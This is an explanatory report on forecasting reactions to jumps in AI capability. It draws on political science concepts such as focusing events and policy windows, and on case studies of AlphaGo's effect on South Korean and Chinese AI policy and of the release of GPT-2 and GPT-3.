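# Forecasting how governments, markets and the public react to jumps in AI capability

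## What counts as a reaction, a forecast and a wake-up moment

Artificial intelligence has advanced in steps that most people outside the field did not expect. Some steps set off large reactions: governments wrote rules or started funding programmes, investors repriced companies in a day, and millions of people took up a product or began to worry about it. Other steps went almost unnoticed. The best-known cases run from AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat a champion at the board game Go in 2016, to the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Little has been written specifically about forecasting such reactions. People who try it borrow from technology forecasting, which predicts when a system will be able to do something, and from political science research on why governments take up some problems and not others. These forecasts matter to people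 who plan for AI safety because many of their plans work only if other people respond in a particular way.

One such plan appeared in *An AI Threat Looms and We Are Not Prepared* (2026), an opinion column in The Progressive by a university student who had interviewed AI safety researchers. The student complains that American state bills on AI deal with routine oversight and that nothing exists for a crisis, and asks for "prepared legislation on the shelf", ready to pass when there is political support. A post on the forum LessWrong, *We should prepare a playbook for the day after a warning*, makes a similar proposal. Its author imagines an AI model going badly wrong "in 6 months or 6 years", perhaps by releasing a virus that kills hundreds, and expects the public to demand action. The author fears that governments without a good answer ready will choose policies that sound good but do harm.

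Drafting the law is the cheap part. For the plan to succeed, several other things have to go right:

- An accident has to happen, early enough for a law to make a difference and bad enough for people outside the field to notice.
- People have to blame AI for it. This step can fail even after an enormous disaster. According to AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023), a catalogue of events that activists used to argue for controls on technologies, the suspicion that COVID-19 came from a laboratory led to some efforts to ban risky virus research and to no significant change of policy.
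- The alarmed people have to include some who can pass laws, and they have to want limits on AI, as opposed to better defences or a faster national programme.
- They have to pick this draft over its rivals and pass it before they turn to something else.

Suppose each of these four has a 70 percent chance of coming true if the earlier ones do. The chance of all four is then 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 24 percent. The numbers are invented, but a plan can look sound at every step and still fail most of the time.

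The column's author also warns that an AI catastrophe "might not announce itself", and a catastrophe that nobody recognises creates no opportunity for political action. The column's second proposal is a legal power, created in advance, to shut down a dangerous system as soon as a crisis begins. That power would not depend on public alarm after an accident, but Congress would have to grant it without an accident to build support.

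### Jumps, accidents and warnings

A capability jump is a new AI system, or a public demonstration of one, that does something most observers did not expect yet. A reaction is a change, after a capability jump or an accident, in what governments, markets or the public do or believe. The definition does not require the event to have caused the change, because a law that passes six months after an accident may have been in draft for years.

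An advance that impresses people differs from an accident that frightens them. When a program wins a board game, nobody is hurt, and observers may respond with admiration, envy or money. When an AI system breaks into a company's computers, there is a victim, and usually an argument about whom to blame. The same event can do both, since a demonstration of skill at hacking is also a demonstration of danger. Nor does the kind of event settle the reaction. The cloning of Dolly the sheep harmed no one and had little to do with genetically modified crops, yet AI Impacts lists it, with mad cow disease, among the events behind a rise in European opposition to such crops between 1996 and 1999. (The group says that it checked some of its entries only lightly, and this link is a loose one.)

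A warning shot is an event that reveals a serious danger while there is still time to act on it. Writers on AI risk use the phrase in several ways. One definition that AI Impacts quotes requires a global catastrophe that lowers the risk of human extinction by making people more concerned about later catastrophes. AI Impacts' catalogue distinguishes a warning shot from a "fire alarm", which creates common knowledge that action is due and socially acceptable, and from a "Sputnik moment", in which a country typically discovers that a competitor has a technology it lacks. Under the broader definition used here, an event can be a warning shot even if it causes no mass harm and nobody responds to it.

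A wake-up moment is the point when a group that can act starts to take a danger seriously. A single event, a run of small incidents, a book or a few private conversations may cause one. The staff of an AI company can have one when legislators do not, and vice versa. A wake-up strategy is a plan that succeeds only if a future event moves governments, companies or the public to act. The law on the shelf fits this definition, but the shutdown power that Congress grants beforehand does not. People who work on AI risk disagree about whether anyone should rely on such strategies.

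### Focusing events, policy windows and the attention cycle

Political scientists have studied a more general version of this problem since at least the 1970s. Three of their ideas recur in arguments about AI, often with little attention to what those scholars originally claimed.

A focusing event is a sudden, harmful and widely noticed event that puts a problem on the political agenda. John Kingdon coined the term in 1984 and used it for disasters, "a powerful symbol that catches on", and even a policymaker's personal experience. Birkland, a political scientist who studies disasters, later argued that this was too broad. His *After Disaster* (1997), a study of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, defines a focusing event as a sudden, relatively rare event that people can reasonably call harmful or see as a sign of possible future harm. The harm must also fall, or be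 able to fall, on a particular place or community, and policymakers and the public must learn of the event at virtually the same time, which leaves officials no quiet period to prepare a response.

Birkland speaks of *potential* focusing events. DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021) explain in *During Disaster* that nobody can know beforehand how much an event will focus attention, and many disasters fail to mobilise anyone for long. Severity helps an event mobilise people, and so does a believable claim that no one could have foreseen it. Framing also matters because it narrows the range of solutions that seem to fit.

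AI fits the definition unevenly. Kingdon's version would include a televised AI victory at a board game, but Birkland's probably would not, unless one argues that the game revealed a future harm. Much of AI progress reaches officials as what Kingdon called indicators, such as test scores, usage figures and evaluation reports. DeLeo and colleagues note that indicators are often too weak to win attention by themselves. But when they accumulate very quickly, as case counts did in the 2014 Ebola epidemic, they can reach the agenda much as a sudden disaster would. This pattern may suit AI better than the earthquake does. COVID-19 met few of Birkland's conditions, since experts had expected a pandemic and it struck no single place, but it still took over the agendas of Congress and the press.

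Kingdon's larger theory concerns what happens once people are paying attention. A policy window is a short period in which attention, an available proposal and political will coincide, so that a law or rule can pass. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016), in *Multiple streams analysis*, set out the argument. One might expect officials to notice a problem, then look for solutions, then choose the best. Kingdon held that these are three separate "streams", each moving at its own speed:

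1. In the problem stream, attention lurches. Officials can attend to only a few of the problems in front of them, and a crisis can push one up the list or knock it off.
2. In the policy stream, proposals mature slowly. Specialists circulate an idea, object to it and trim it until it looks workable, affordable and acceptable to elected politicians. This takes far longer than a burst of attention lasts, so the proposal usually has to exist first.
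3. In the politics stream, the people in power need a motive. Sometimes they change their minds because the national mood seems to have shifted. Often the motive arrives only with a new government.

When Kingdon's three streams meet, advocates he called policy entrepreneurs can attach their favourite solution to the problem of the day. Most policy windows close before anyone has used them. According to the summary in the Commons Library's *Assessing and Opening Policy Windows*, they close when the problem seems fixed, the crisis passes, an important official leaves, or no single proposal stands out. AI policy specialists who keep many competing drafts should worry about the last of these.

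All this gives some support to drafting legislation before a crisis. gabsherm's *The Pre-Positioning Problem*, a project on how people worried about AI can influence policy in a crisis, draws on Kingdon to argue that organisations with proposals and contacts ready beforehand have a disproportionate influence on new laws. A draft could even help to create its own policy window, since Cairney and Zahariadis report that attention to a problem may rise and last only when policymakers know that a solution exists. But a draft supplies only one of Kingdon's three streams, and a legislature whose majority dislikes regulation can agree that the accident was terrible and still not pass the draft.

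The third idea is the "issue-attention cycle", which describes how public attention changes over time. *Up and Down with Ecology* (Downs, 1972) proposes that American public attention to domestic problems moves through five stages. In the first, the problem exists and conditions are often at their worst, but only some experts or interest groups are alarmed. In the second, often after dramatic events, the public discovers the problem, becomes alarmed and is eager to solve it quickly. In the third, people learn that a solution would be expensive and, harder still, that the problem often comes from arrangements that benefit many people, as smog comes from cars. In the fourth, interest declines because some people are discouraged, some feel threatened and some are bored, and a newer problem is usually starting to draw attention. In the fifth, the issue lingers, with occasional revivals of interest.

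Downs thought that the agencies and programmes governments create during the enthusiasm usually survive it, and that the problem keeps a higher level of attention than it had before its discovery. Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, found a similar lasting effect in the record of US federal agencies. They also noted that Downs never made clear whether people discover the cost of solving the problem before or after the government acts. This order is central to a wake-up strategy. A law already in force when the cost becomes plain has an agency and a staff to defend it, but if companies and their customers work out the cost while the bill is still in committee, enthusiasm may run out before the vote. Probably the best argument for drafting a bill in advance is that it shortens the time to a vote.

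Birkland was more hopeful than Downs that an event could have lasting effects. DeLeo and colleagues give the example of the 1989 Exxon Valdez oil spill off Alaska, which ended a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. They contrast this with American school shootings, which repeatedly draw attention but seldom change policy because rival camps flood the debate with their own accounts of the problem.

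### Three kinds of forecast

Some predictions about reactions are much easier to check than others. The easiest are resolvable forecasts, which give a probability, a date and a test precise enough that anyone can later tell whether the event happened. An example is a 20 percent chance that, by the end of 2028, the US Congress will give a federal agency the power to shut down an AI system. One such forecast is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, since unlikely things happen, but a large number of them can be graded with scoring rules.

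A written scenario is a story in which one event leads to another. Unlike a percentage, it can show why a government might react as it does and how a rival might answer. But each added detail makes the whole story less probable, even as it makes the story more convincing. To judge a scenario fairly, a reader has to break it into separate claims and work out which ones the author meant as predictions and which only as vivid detail.

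The remaining kind of forecast is an assumption inside a plan, which the planner may never have thought of as a forecast. *We should prepare a playbook for the day after a warning* describes a hypothetical accident and assumes that the public will call for action afterwards. That assumption is a forecast, but the post gives it no probability or deadline. Plans can also assume that people will not respond to a danger as it becomes visible, and this is just as easy to leave unstated. The tendency to predict disaster by making this assumption is called sleepwalk bias.

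Such assumptions are very hard to judge in hindsight. People tend to remember having expected whatever happened, and a planner who wrote down no number has nothing to check that memory against. If an accident leads to no law, the planner can also say that it was too small and that the real warning is still to come. The theory that warning shots produce action can even become true by definition, if people use "warning shot" only for events that produced action. Kingdon's vocabulary carries the same risk, because people can easily say that a window was open whenever a law passed and closed whenever one did not. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, counted 334 articles that applied his framework between 2014 and 2022, and they repeat an earlier reviewer's complaint that its users adopt the same terms without agreeing on definitions.

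A planner can fix this by writing the assumption down beforehand as a conditional forecast. For example, the planner might forecast that if an AI system causes at least a hundred deaths before 2030, there is a 40 percent chance that Congress will pass a binding limit on AI development within the next twelve months. The forecast can be checked against what Congress does if such an accident happens, and it lapses untested if none does.

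### Five questions for every case

A lost board game, a fall in share prices and a security breach have little in common, so comparing them is useful only if we ask the same questions about each.

1. Who noticed? Programmers, investors, ministers and the general public follow different news. Some of this is measurable: DeLeo and colleagues, for example, counted mentions of diseases in the *New York Times* and in the record of debates in Congress.
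2. How fast did they react? Share prices can move within hours and legislatures may take years, so a forecast of a "quick" reaction means little until it names the group.
3. In which direction did they move?
4. What did they do? A speech, a budget, a new agency and a binding rule are very different results. Even a new law can be a weak one. Many laws that follow disasters, DeLeo and colleagues point out, mainly send more money to existing institutions without asking whether existing policy worked.
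5. How long did it last? Attention, spending and institutions fade at different rates, as Downs observed, and each needs its own answer.

The direction of a reaction causes the most trouble, because "the government acted" can describe opposite policies. A government that takes AI seriously may restrict it, or may race to build it before a rival does. A forecast that the government would wake up would count as correct in both cases. Some measures can also be hard to classify as either restricting AI or speeding it up. *We should prepare a playbook for the day after a warning* describes strict limits on releasing AI models, with no limits on training them, as actively harmful. One reader replied that such limits would reduce the return on investment and so slow the whole industry down. Another answered that they would also hide what companies were building and leave less chance to test weaker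 systems in public before much stronger ones arrived.

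## AlphaGo, 2016–2017: China, South Korea and the comparison with Sputnik

AlphaGo's victories are the standard example of a jump in AI capability that led a government to act. In the usual account, a program owned by an American company beat Asia's best Go players, and China responded with a national plan to lead the world in AI. The dates support part of that account. South Korea is discussed less often, but it is the clearer case of a government acting because of a match.

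Go is a two-player board game that people in China have played for thousands of years. Top professionals are stars there and in South Korea and Japan. The London company DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014, built the Go program AlphaGo. In March 2016 AlphaGo played five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, the dominant professional of the previous decade. It won all but the fourth, according to Wikipedia's *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol*. In May 2017, in China, it beat Ke Jie, then the world's best player, three games to none.

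Go had been hard for computers because it has too many possible moves to search and because it is hard to tell mid-game who is ahead. AlphaGo used neural networks to suggest promising moves and to estimate who was winning, so it had to search far fewer lines of play. It improved by playing against itself. Elsa Kania, an analyst of Chinese technology policy, wrote in The Diplomat's *China's AI Agenda Advances* that AlphaGo's win came at least ten years before experts had expected it. According to Quartz, experts held that expectation in 2014. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had surprised specialists much less. Almost all of them had expected it to win, according to *Does AlphaGo actually play Go?* (2019).

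By early 2016, anyone who followed the research had some notice. In January, DeepMind announced AlphaGo's 5–0 win over the European champion, Fan Hui. In February, Kim, Ahn and Chu (2016) warned that the human lead at Go might end sooner than people thought. Their report, *AlphaGo의 인공지능* ("AlphaGo's artificial intelligence"), was written for a South Korean software policy institute. Go players mostly disagreed. Lynn, writing when AlphaGo was two games up on Lee Sedol, recalled that Lee and other leading professionals had been confident of an overwhelming human victory.

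All these predictions were about a game. Nobody seems to have published a forecast before the match of what any government would do if AlphaGo won, so there is no forecast to grade, only later claims about what the match had caused.

### South Korea's trillion won

On 14 March, with one game of the match still to play, South Korea's industry ministry met experts and promised to raise yearly research funding for robots, self-driving cars and drones from 13 billion won to 20 billion, as ETNews' *Need for Public and Private Corporation Is Urgent* reported. On 17 March, two days after the last game, President Park Geun-hye held what HeraldK's *Park to set up science and technology council to overhaul R&D* called a "hastily-arranged meeting" with officials and AI experts. The same day, the government announced that it would spend 1 trillion won (about $840 million) on the AI industry by 2020.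 Six large companies, including Samsung Electronics and Hyundai Motor, agreed to join a new research centre.

President Park called AlphaGo a wake-up call, and Gizmodo quotes her as saying that Koreans were "ironically lucky" to have learned the importance of AI "before it is too late". Many Koreans took the defeat harder. South China Morning Post's *Now it's personal* cites a headline about AI's "horrifying evolution" and a Go correspondent who said that many people drank alcohol after one of the games. Park treated this gloom as a reason to build more AI, though it could also have led to demands for limits.

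The government was already on course to spend most of the trillion won. 이동욱 (Lee Dong-wook), a researcher at a state science-planning institute, added up the existing programmes in *지능정보 분야 투자우선순위 설정에 관한 연구*, a paper on priorities for AI investment. They cost 135.2 billion won in 2016, and Lee projected that they would cost 744.1 billion in total from 2016 to 2020. The announcement therefore left room for about 260 billion won of new spending, roughly a quarter of the announced total.

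The existing funding also included little for machine learning, the field that produced AlphaGo. In 2016 machine learning received 2.9 billion won, while brain science received 47.6 billion. Lee Dong-wook observed that once the government had announced its plans, ministries and companies competed hard for the funds, and that some projects were AI in name only.

Gizmodo reported that even the research centre was in preparation before the match. ETNews said the science ministry had decided to "speed up" its work on an AI strategy, which implies that some of the work already existed. The match probably explains almost all of the announcement's timing, but it explains much less of the content.

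The interest lasted. On 10 August 2016 a government strategy meeting approved a further AI project worth 768 billion won. If all of that was additional, the March figures understate the eventual increase. A long-term plan covering several ministries followed on 27 December (Sung and Hwang, 2017, *A Review of Intelligent Society Studies*). Park lost office in 2017, but her successor's administration kept funding AI. According to the *Korea National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence 2019* (South Korean government, 2019), ministers set aside 1.7 trillion won for data, networks and AI in the 2020 budget, 50 percent more than the year before. That category is wider than the one in the 2016 announcement, so the two sums do not show how fast AI spending itself grew.

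### Was AlphaGo China's "Sputnik moment"?

More than 280 million people in China watched the Lee Sedol match live, according to *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023). Axios' *China declares AI war with U.S* (2017) reported that the Chinese authorities blocked live coverage when Ke Jie played the following year. Two months after that match, China had a national AI plan, and journalists linked it to Ke's defeat. In a typical example, South China Morning Post's *‘Made in China 2025’* says the defeat "spurred China into a concerted, state-directed effort to catch up".

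The best-known advocate of the comparison with Sputnik is Kai-Fu Lee, who ran a venture-capital fund in Beijing and invested in AI companies. In a passage of his book *AI Superpowers* that Asia Society published, Lee applies the comparison to the people of Zhongguancun, Beijing's technology district, for whom AlphaGo was "both a challenge and an inspiration". Elsewhere in the book, in lines quoted in *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data* (2021), he concedes that the excitement "didn't quite rival America's reaction to Sputnik". Lee's account is good evidence about investors and engineers, but weaker evidence about the State Council, China's cabinet, which issued the plan.

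The main testimony about how officials reacted comes from two professors who advised the government on AI and spoke to *The New York Times* in July 2017. Other outlets repeated their account without naming them, and in terms of varying strength. Quartz reported the professors as saying that the Go defeats "played a role" in the government's ambitions. An August article on the website of the think tank CNAS (2017) said the games had "galvanized" politicians. *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (Ding 2018), a study from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, describes the match as "prompting immediate reconsideration" of AI strategy among officials. All three rely on the same newspaper article, so they count as one piece of evidence. The professors were close enough to the drafting to know what officials were thinking, but they were looking back after more than a year, when the plan was news and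 the Go story was an easy way to explain it.

Ding also set out to correct the belief that Chinese AI planning began with the 2017 plan. The table combines Ding's dates with those in Kania's article, New America's *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* (2018) and *Innovation ecosystems theory revisited* (2025).

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 2015 | Robin Li, head of the search company Baidu, proposes a state-funded "China Brain" project |
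| July 2015 | The State Council's "Internet Plus" plan includes support for AI companies |
| 9–15 March 2016 | AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol |
| April 2016 | Three Chinese government bodies publish a plan for the robot industry |
| May 2016 | Four agencies publish a three-year AI plan under Internet Plus |
| By July 2016 | Central authorities approve the drafting of a new national AI plan |
| July 2016 | The State Council lists 15 scientific "megaprojects", none devoted to AI as a whole |
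| October and December 2016 | The Obama administration publishes three reports on AI |
| December 2016 | AI ranks sixth among 69 tasks in a State Council plan for new industries |
| February 2017 | "AI 2.0" joins the list as a sixteenth megaproject |
| May 2017 | AlphaGo beats Ke Jie |
| 20 July 2017 | The State Council releases the national AI plan, which it had completed on 8 July |

Ke Jie's defeat cannot have started the process, because the State Council had approved the drafting of the plan a year earlier. The defeat came about six weeks before the Council finished the text, and it may have affected the publicity. The American reports also came too late to explain the decision to draft a plan, but they could have shaped its contents.

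The Lee Sedol match took place about four months before the approval, early enough to have influenced it. Kania concluded that the match catalysed the decision "in part". But the approved plan built on earlier research led by Pan Yunhe of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, and Kania thought the first push may have come from companies. Baidu had opened a deep-learning institute in 2013, and Kania noticed that the eventual plan resembled Robin Li's 2015 proposal.

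*Heading toward Artificial Intelligence 2.0* (Pan, 2016) explains why China should promote a new generation of AI. It mentions AlphaGo as a breakthrough that "shocked much of the media", alongside hospital software, search engines and robot sales. The causes Pan stresses are larger supplies of data, the spread of sensors and networks, and demand from cities and industry. An engineering journal is unlikely to reveal political motives, so the paper does not rule out that AlphaGo shocked ministers. It does show that Pan, whose research the plan built on, could make the case without relying on Go.

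The list of megaprojects is harder to reconcile with the claim that AlphaGo's victory was a Sputnik moment that changed Chinese leaders' minds at once. They chose 15 scientific priorities in July 2016, four months after the match. The list included big data and smart manufacturing with robotics, but AI was not added as a separate priority until seven months later. Even if the match caused an emergency, the planning system moved at its normal speed.

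Bureaucratic rivalry explains some of the plan's form. In *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, 2017), Triolo and Webster describe the declining Ministry of Science and Technology as the plan's driving force. In *Beijing's AI Strategy*, Laskai similarly argues that ministries, provinces and large companies already treated AI as a priority, and that the science ministry wanted to recover its authority over a field that others were starting to lead. In Kingdon's terms, the ministry was acting as a policy entrepreneur.

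Ding and the two professors disagree less than it seems. Ding repeats their testimony and calls the match "one turning point" in China's view of AI. The professors described a change in officials' sense of urgency, while Ding traced where the policies came from, and a government can become more worried and still turn to programmes it already has. Ding found that AI's place among a small number of explicit national priorities and its substantial funding were new in 2016 and 2017. A shock could plausibly produce both changes.

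### Leadership and safety in the Chinese plan

The State Council called for China's AI to keep pace with the most advanced countries by 2020, for some of its technology to lead the world by 2025, and for China to be "the world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030. DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) also gives output targets for the core AI industry of more than 150 billion yuan in 2020, 400 billion in 2025 and 1 trillion (about $150 billion) in 2030. Ding calculated that meeting the 2020 output target required the industry to grow tenfold in three years.

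The plan does not mention AlphaGo when explaining why China needed it. It cites big data, supercomputing and brain science, and criticizes developed countries for issuing AI strategies to seize the initiative. That criticism fits the American reports of late 2016 better than it fits a Go match. The omission is only weak evidence that the match did not matter, because governments do not always give their real reasons in public, especially when the reason is an embarrassing defeat.

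The plan devotes much less space to safety than to growth, but it warns that AI could disrupt employment, violate privacy and unsettle international relations, and it calls for "safe, reliable, and controllable development". Its targets include ethical norms and rules in some areas by 2020, and the first AI laws and a capacity to assess and control AI security by 2025. Triolo and Webster thought this unusually far-sighted for the time. Regulation was meant to accompany expansion without slowing it. The plan also calls for AI to help the state maintain "social stability", which suggests that "controllable" means something different here than it would to safety researchers.

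Creemers called the plan "not a moonshot" and compared it to a list of wishes for Santa, with few details about how to fulfil them. The plan still led to action. By November 2017 the science ministry had an office to coordinate the work of some 15 agencies, and in December the industry ministry published a three-year programme with targets for particular products. Kania estimated that as many as 19 cities and provinces were working on AI policies by early 2018. New America was more cautious, because earlier national drives for the "internet of things" (2008) and big data (2013) had seemed to fade, and because private companies had started most of the AI work that officials were now taking credit for.

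### The United States and Europe

Americans and Europeans also noticed AlphaGo, but it had not beaten a national champion of theirs, and no Western government called an emergency meeting the week of the match. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* describes the match as far less significant in Western cultures than in China.

The American government did publish AI plans that year. SPRi, the institute where Kim and colleagues worked, listed a research strategy and a broader report on preparing for AI, both from October 2016, and a December report on automation and the economy. The research strategy's subjects included long-term investment, safety and security, and the ethical and legal effects of AI. This response was calmer and more even-handed than the Asian ones, but *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) reports that the Trump administration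 abandoned the effort and concentrated on military AI and cybersecurity. The European Commission did not publish its first AI strategy until April 2018, and by then so much else had happened in AI that it would be hard to attribute the strategy to a Go match from two years before.

The Chinese plan did alarm Americans. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* dates American fears of losing an AI race to 2017, when people in technology and defence read the State Council's targets. A commentary published by the Council on Foreign Relations called for a surge of American "focus and funding" like the one that followed Sputnik. The AlphaGo match itself had little effect on Washington, but it may have helped to produce the Chinese plan, which had a much larger effect. A forecaster who looked only at each country's direct response to AlphaGo would have missed the American reaction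 to the plan.

### What happened after Sputnik

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik 1, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October 1957. RUSI's *What Would a ‘Sputnik Moment’ for US–China AI Competition Look Like?* describes panic in the United States over the apparent gap in space technology. The Council on Foreign Relations commentary explains that the launch had such force because Americans learned at the same moment that they were behind in rocketry and that rocketry was critical. A rocket that could put a satellite into orbit could also carry a nuclear warhead across an ocean. AlphaGo posed no such threat, and Chinese officials had to work out for themselves that a method for winning at Go might have economic or military uses.

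"Panic" describes American politicians and newspapers better than it describes the public. In polls taken in the weeks after Sputnik's launch, many people said it had hurt the country's prestige, but many expected the United States to make the next big scientific advance. The pressure on Congress came at least as much from senators who saw a chance to attack President Eisenhower, and from scientists and educators who had wanted federal money for years, as from the public.

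Congress passed two major laws in 1958, both of which built on earlier work. The National Aeronautics and Space Act, which Eisenhower signed in July, created NASA from the staff and laboratories of an aeronautics agency that dated from 1915. The country had already announced its own satellite programme in 1955. The National Defense Education Act, signed in September, provided roughly a billion dollars over several years for student loans and for teaching science, mathematics and foreign languages. Supporters of federal aid to education had repeatedly failed to pass it, but after Sputnik they could present it as a matter of defence.

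So the original Sputnik moment was partly an acceleration as well, which makes it a better match for China in 2016 than people who use the phrase usually intend. There are two large differences. Congress took less than a year to create a new agency by law, while China took 16 months from the Lee Sedol match to a statement of priorities. And the space race soon acquired a goal that anyone could check, landing a person on the Moon and returning them safely, whereas the Chinese targets for "world-leading" AI were vague enough to argue about for decades. (Commentators revived the phrase in January 2025 for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that alarmed Americans.)

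### How much the match caused

The Chinese and South Korean governments both responded to AlphaGo by spending money on AI, setting targets and recruiting companies. China also promised future rules, but neither government responded by restraining AI. Officials in both countries believed they were losing a race, and a planner who had expected the match to make them cautious would have got the direction of their response wrong.

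The size of the effect is harder to determine, because we can't observe what would have happened without the match. The United States offers a rough comparison. Few Americans cared about Go, yet the White House published an AI strategy within seven months of Lee Sedol's defeat, so a national AI plan from this period is weak evidence of a shock. Progress in machine learning and investment in it gave every large government a reason to write one. Ding notes that in China, investment in new AI companies between 2014 and 2016 exceeded the total for all earlier years.

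China would therefore probably have produced a national AI plan by 2018 or 2019 even if Lee Sedol had won. The match may well have brought the plan forward by some months, made AI a higher priority and made the language about world leadership bolder. The evidence does not support a much larger effect. AlphaGo's influence is clearer in South Korea, where the date of the 17 March meeting is very hard to explain without it, and perhaps a quarter of the money announced that day was new. But officials had only two days to produce a policy, and they mostly announced plans they already had.

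## GPT-2 and GPT-3, 2019–2021: a large advance with a small public reaction

Hundreds of millions of people watched AlphaGo play. The next large advance in AI was in software that writes, and most people outside the field did not notice it for two and a half years. GPT-2 and GPT-3, both built by the San Francisco laboratory OpenAI, are language models, which are programs that learn from a great deal of text to predict the next word and write by doing so repeatedly.

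### GPT-2 and the staged release

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. The model could continue an opening sentence for several paragraphs in the same style, although it often needed a few tries and sometimes made errors such as describing fires burning under water. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed four possible malicious uses: misleading news articles, impersonation, mass-produced abusive or fake content on social media, and mass-produced spam and phishing. OpenAI therefore published only a much smaller version. According to Axios' *Keeping AI away from the bad guys*, no major research group was previously known to have kept AI work secret for safety reasons.

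The list had no dates or probabilities, so it was not a resolvable forecast. OpenAI knew that other researchers could copy the model, so withholding it could only cause a delay, and the plan assumed that people would make use of that delay. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a Stanford University report, describes the aim as gaining time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt. OpenAI also urged governments to monitor AI's capabilities and effects more systematically.

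In May OpenAI adopted what it called a staged release. It published four versions over nine months, from 124 million parameters up to the full 1.5 billion in November. (Parameters are the numbers a model adjusts as it learns, and their count is a rough measure of its size.)

The press reacted immediately, with one headline in The Guardian telling readers to brace for "the robot apocalypse". Many researchers who worked on language thought the fuss was absurd. Zachary Lipton, a machine-learning researcher whose post Zeus News reproduced, called the results "interesting but not surprising" and expected any of dozens of laboratories to match them within a month or two. EFF, an American digital-rights group, objected that journalists had been able to try the full model before independent researchers could, and that OpenAI had offered a list of dangers instead of a rigorous risk assessment. OpenAI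 had drawn a comparison with computer security, where researchers keep a flaw secret until the software's maker has fixed it. EFF rejected the comparison because nobody could issue a fix for believable fake news. At the end of the year, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recalled that people who worked on AI policy had been much more favourable.

In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, Howard (2019) thought that the academic critics had missed the point. Every layperson he had spoken to was stunned. Specialists, including Howard, had warned about misuse for some time, but the wider community took notice only when OpenAI showed a working system. Howard estimated that copying GPT-2 would cost about $100,000, which a foreign government could easily afford but a small group building defences could not. He was sure that people would use the model maliciously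 but did not know whether OpenAI should release it.

When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model in November 2019, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Researchers at the Middlebury Institute, one of OpenAI's partners, had shown that misuse was possible by adapting GPT-2 to write propaganda for four extremist ideologies. OpenAI's detector caught about 95 percent of the full model's text, which the company considered too low to rely on the detector alone. In a survey, people gave the full model's writing a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the next size down, and OpenAI cited this small difference as a reason to release the full model.

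The delay probably does not explain why so little misuse occurred. Several researchers had reproduced the model in whole or in part before November, according to CSET. One of them, Connor Leahy, had planned to publish a copy against OpenAI's wishes but changed his mind after talking to the laboratory and others. OpenAI also monitored forums on fraud and disinformation, and by May 2020, six months after the full model's release, it had found no successful use of the model there. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) suggested in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* that a language model might save a propagandist some labour, but that its text was so unreliable that a person still had to check it, which limited how large an operation could grow.

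By 2024 OpenAI was regularly banning accounts that used its newer models for covert propaganda and phishing. The 2019 list was right about the kinds of misuse, but anyone who read it as a warning about the next year or two would have been wrong. Staged release remained a recommended tactic, though a leak could undo it. Stability AI tried something similar in 2022 with its image generator, Stable Diffusion, and the model leaked after 12 days, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

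### What was new in GPT-3

Brown and colleagues' paper introduced GPT-3 in May 2020. The model had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. Its main novelty was that a user could describe a task in ordinary words, add a few examples, and get an answer with no further training. Until then, developers usually had to fine-tune a language model for each task, such as answering questions or correcting grammar, by training it further on thousands of labelled examples.

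In one demonstration, the researchers gave GPT-3 several made-up words, each with a definition and an example sentence, and then told it that to "screeg" something is to swing a sword at it. The model wrote a sentence about people who "screeghed" at each other and then went out for ice cream. GPT-3 got 65 percent of multiple-choice analogies from an American college entrance exam right, while college applicants averaged 57 percent. On one set of trivia questions, it matched or beat systems fine-tuned for the task. But it could not reverse the letters of a word, and it had trouble with questions a child can answer, such as whether cheese melts in the fridge.

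Another experiment tested the danger that OpenAI had worried about in 2019. About 80 Americans per model read short news articles and judged whether a person or a machine had written each one. They were right 86 percent of the time when the machine was a deliberately bad model and 52 percent of the time when it was GPT-3, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. Brown and colleagues called this "a concerning milestone".

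Researchers had another reason to treat GPT-3 as a jump. Its method was close to GPT-2's, but the model was much larger. Brown and colleagues trained eight models of increasing size and found that performance mostly rose smoothly with size, and that larger models learned more from the examples in a request. If that continued, any company that could pay for a bigger model could expect a more capable one. Few people had plotted the trend, but someone who had might have predicted GPT-3.

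### How little the public noticed

ChatGPT, the chatbot OpenAI released on 30 November 2022, ran on a refined descendant of GPT-3, so the reactions to the two are worth comparing. *Linguistic Landscape of Generative AI Perception* (Murayama, Miyazaki and colleagues, 2024) collected Twitter posts from GPT-3's commercial launch in June 2020 to May 2023. About 498,000 mentioned GPT-3 in almost three years, and about 6 million mentioned ChatGPT in five months, or roughly 80 times as many per day. The gap somewhat overstates the difference in interest, because people tend to name the product they use rather than the model inside it.

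News coverage shows a similar change. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) counted articles about AI in a set of online publications, some of which had hardly covered AI before ChatGPT. The average rose from 132 a month in the six months before ChatGPT to 842 afterwards, and Google searches followed the same pattern. The count does not cover 2020, but it shows that coverage still had a lot of room to grow two years after GPT-3. GPT-3 did get some attention. In September 2020, The Guardian ran an opinion essay that its editors had assembled from eight of the model's outputs.

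Search data also suggest that specialists noticed long before others did. *Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense* (2023) presents Google Trends figures in which search interest in "fine-tuning" climbs from mid-2020, while interest in "large language models" starts to rise only in late 2021. This is weak evidence at most, because "fine-tuning" has other meanings.

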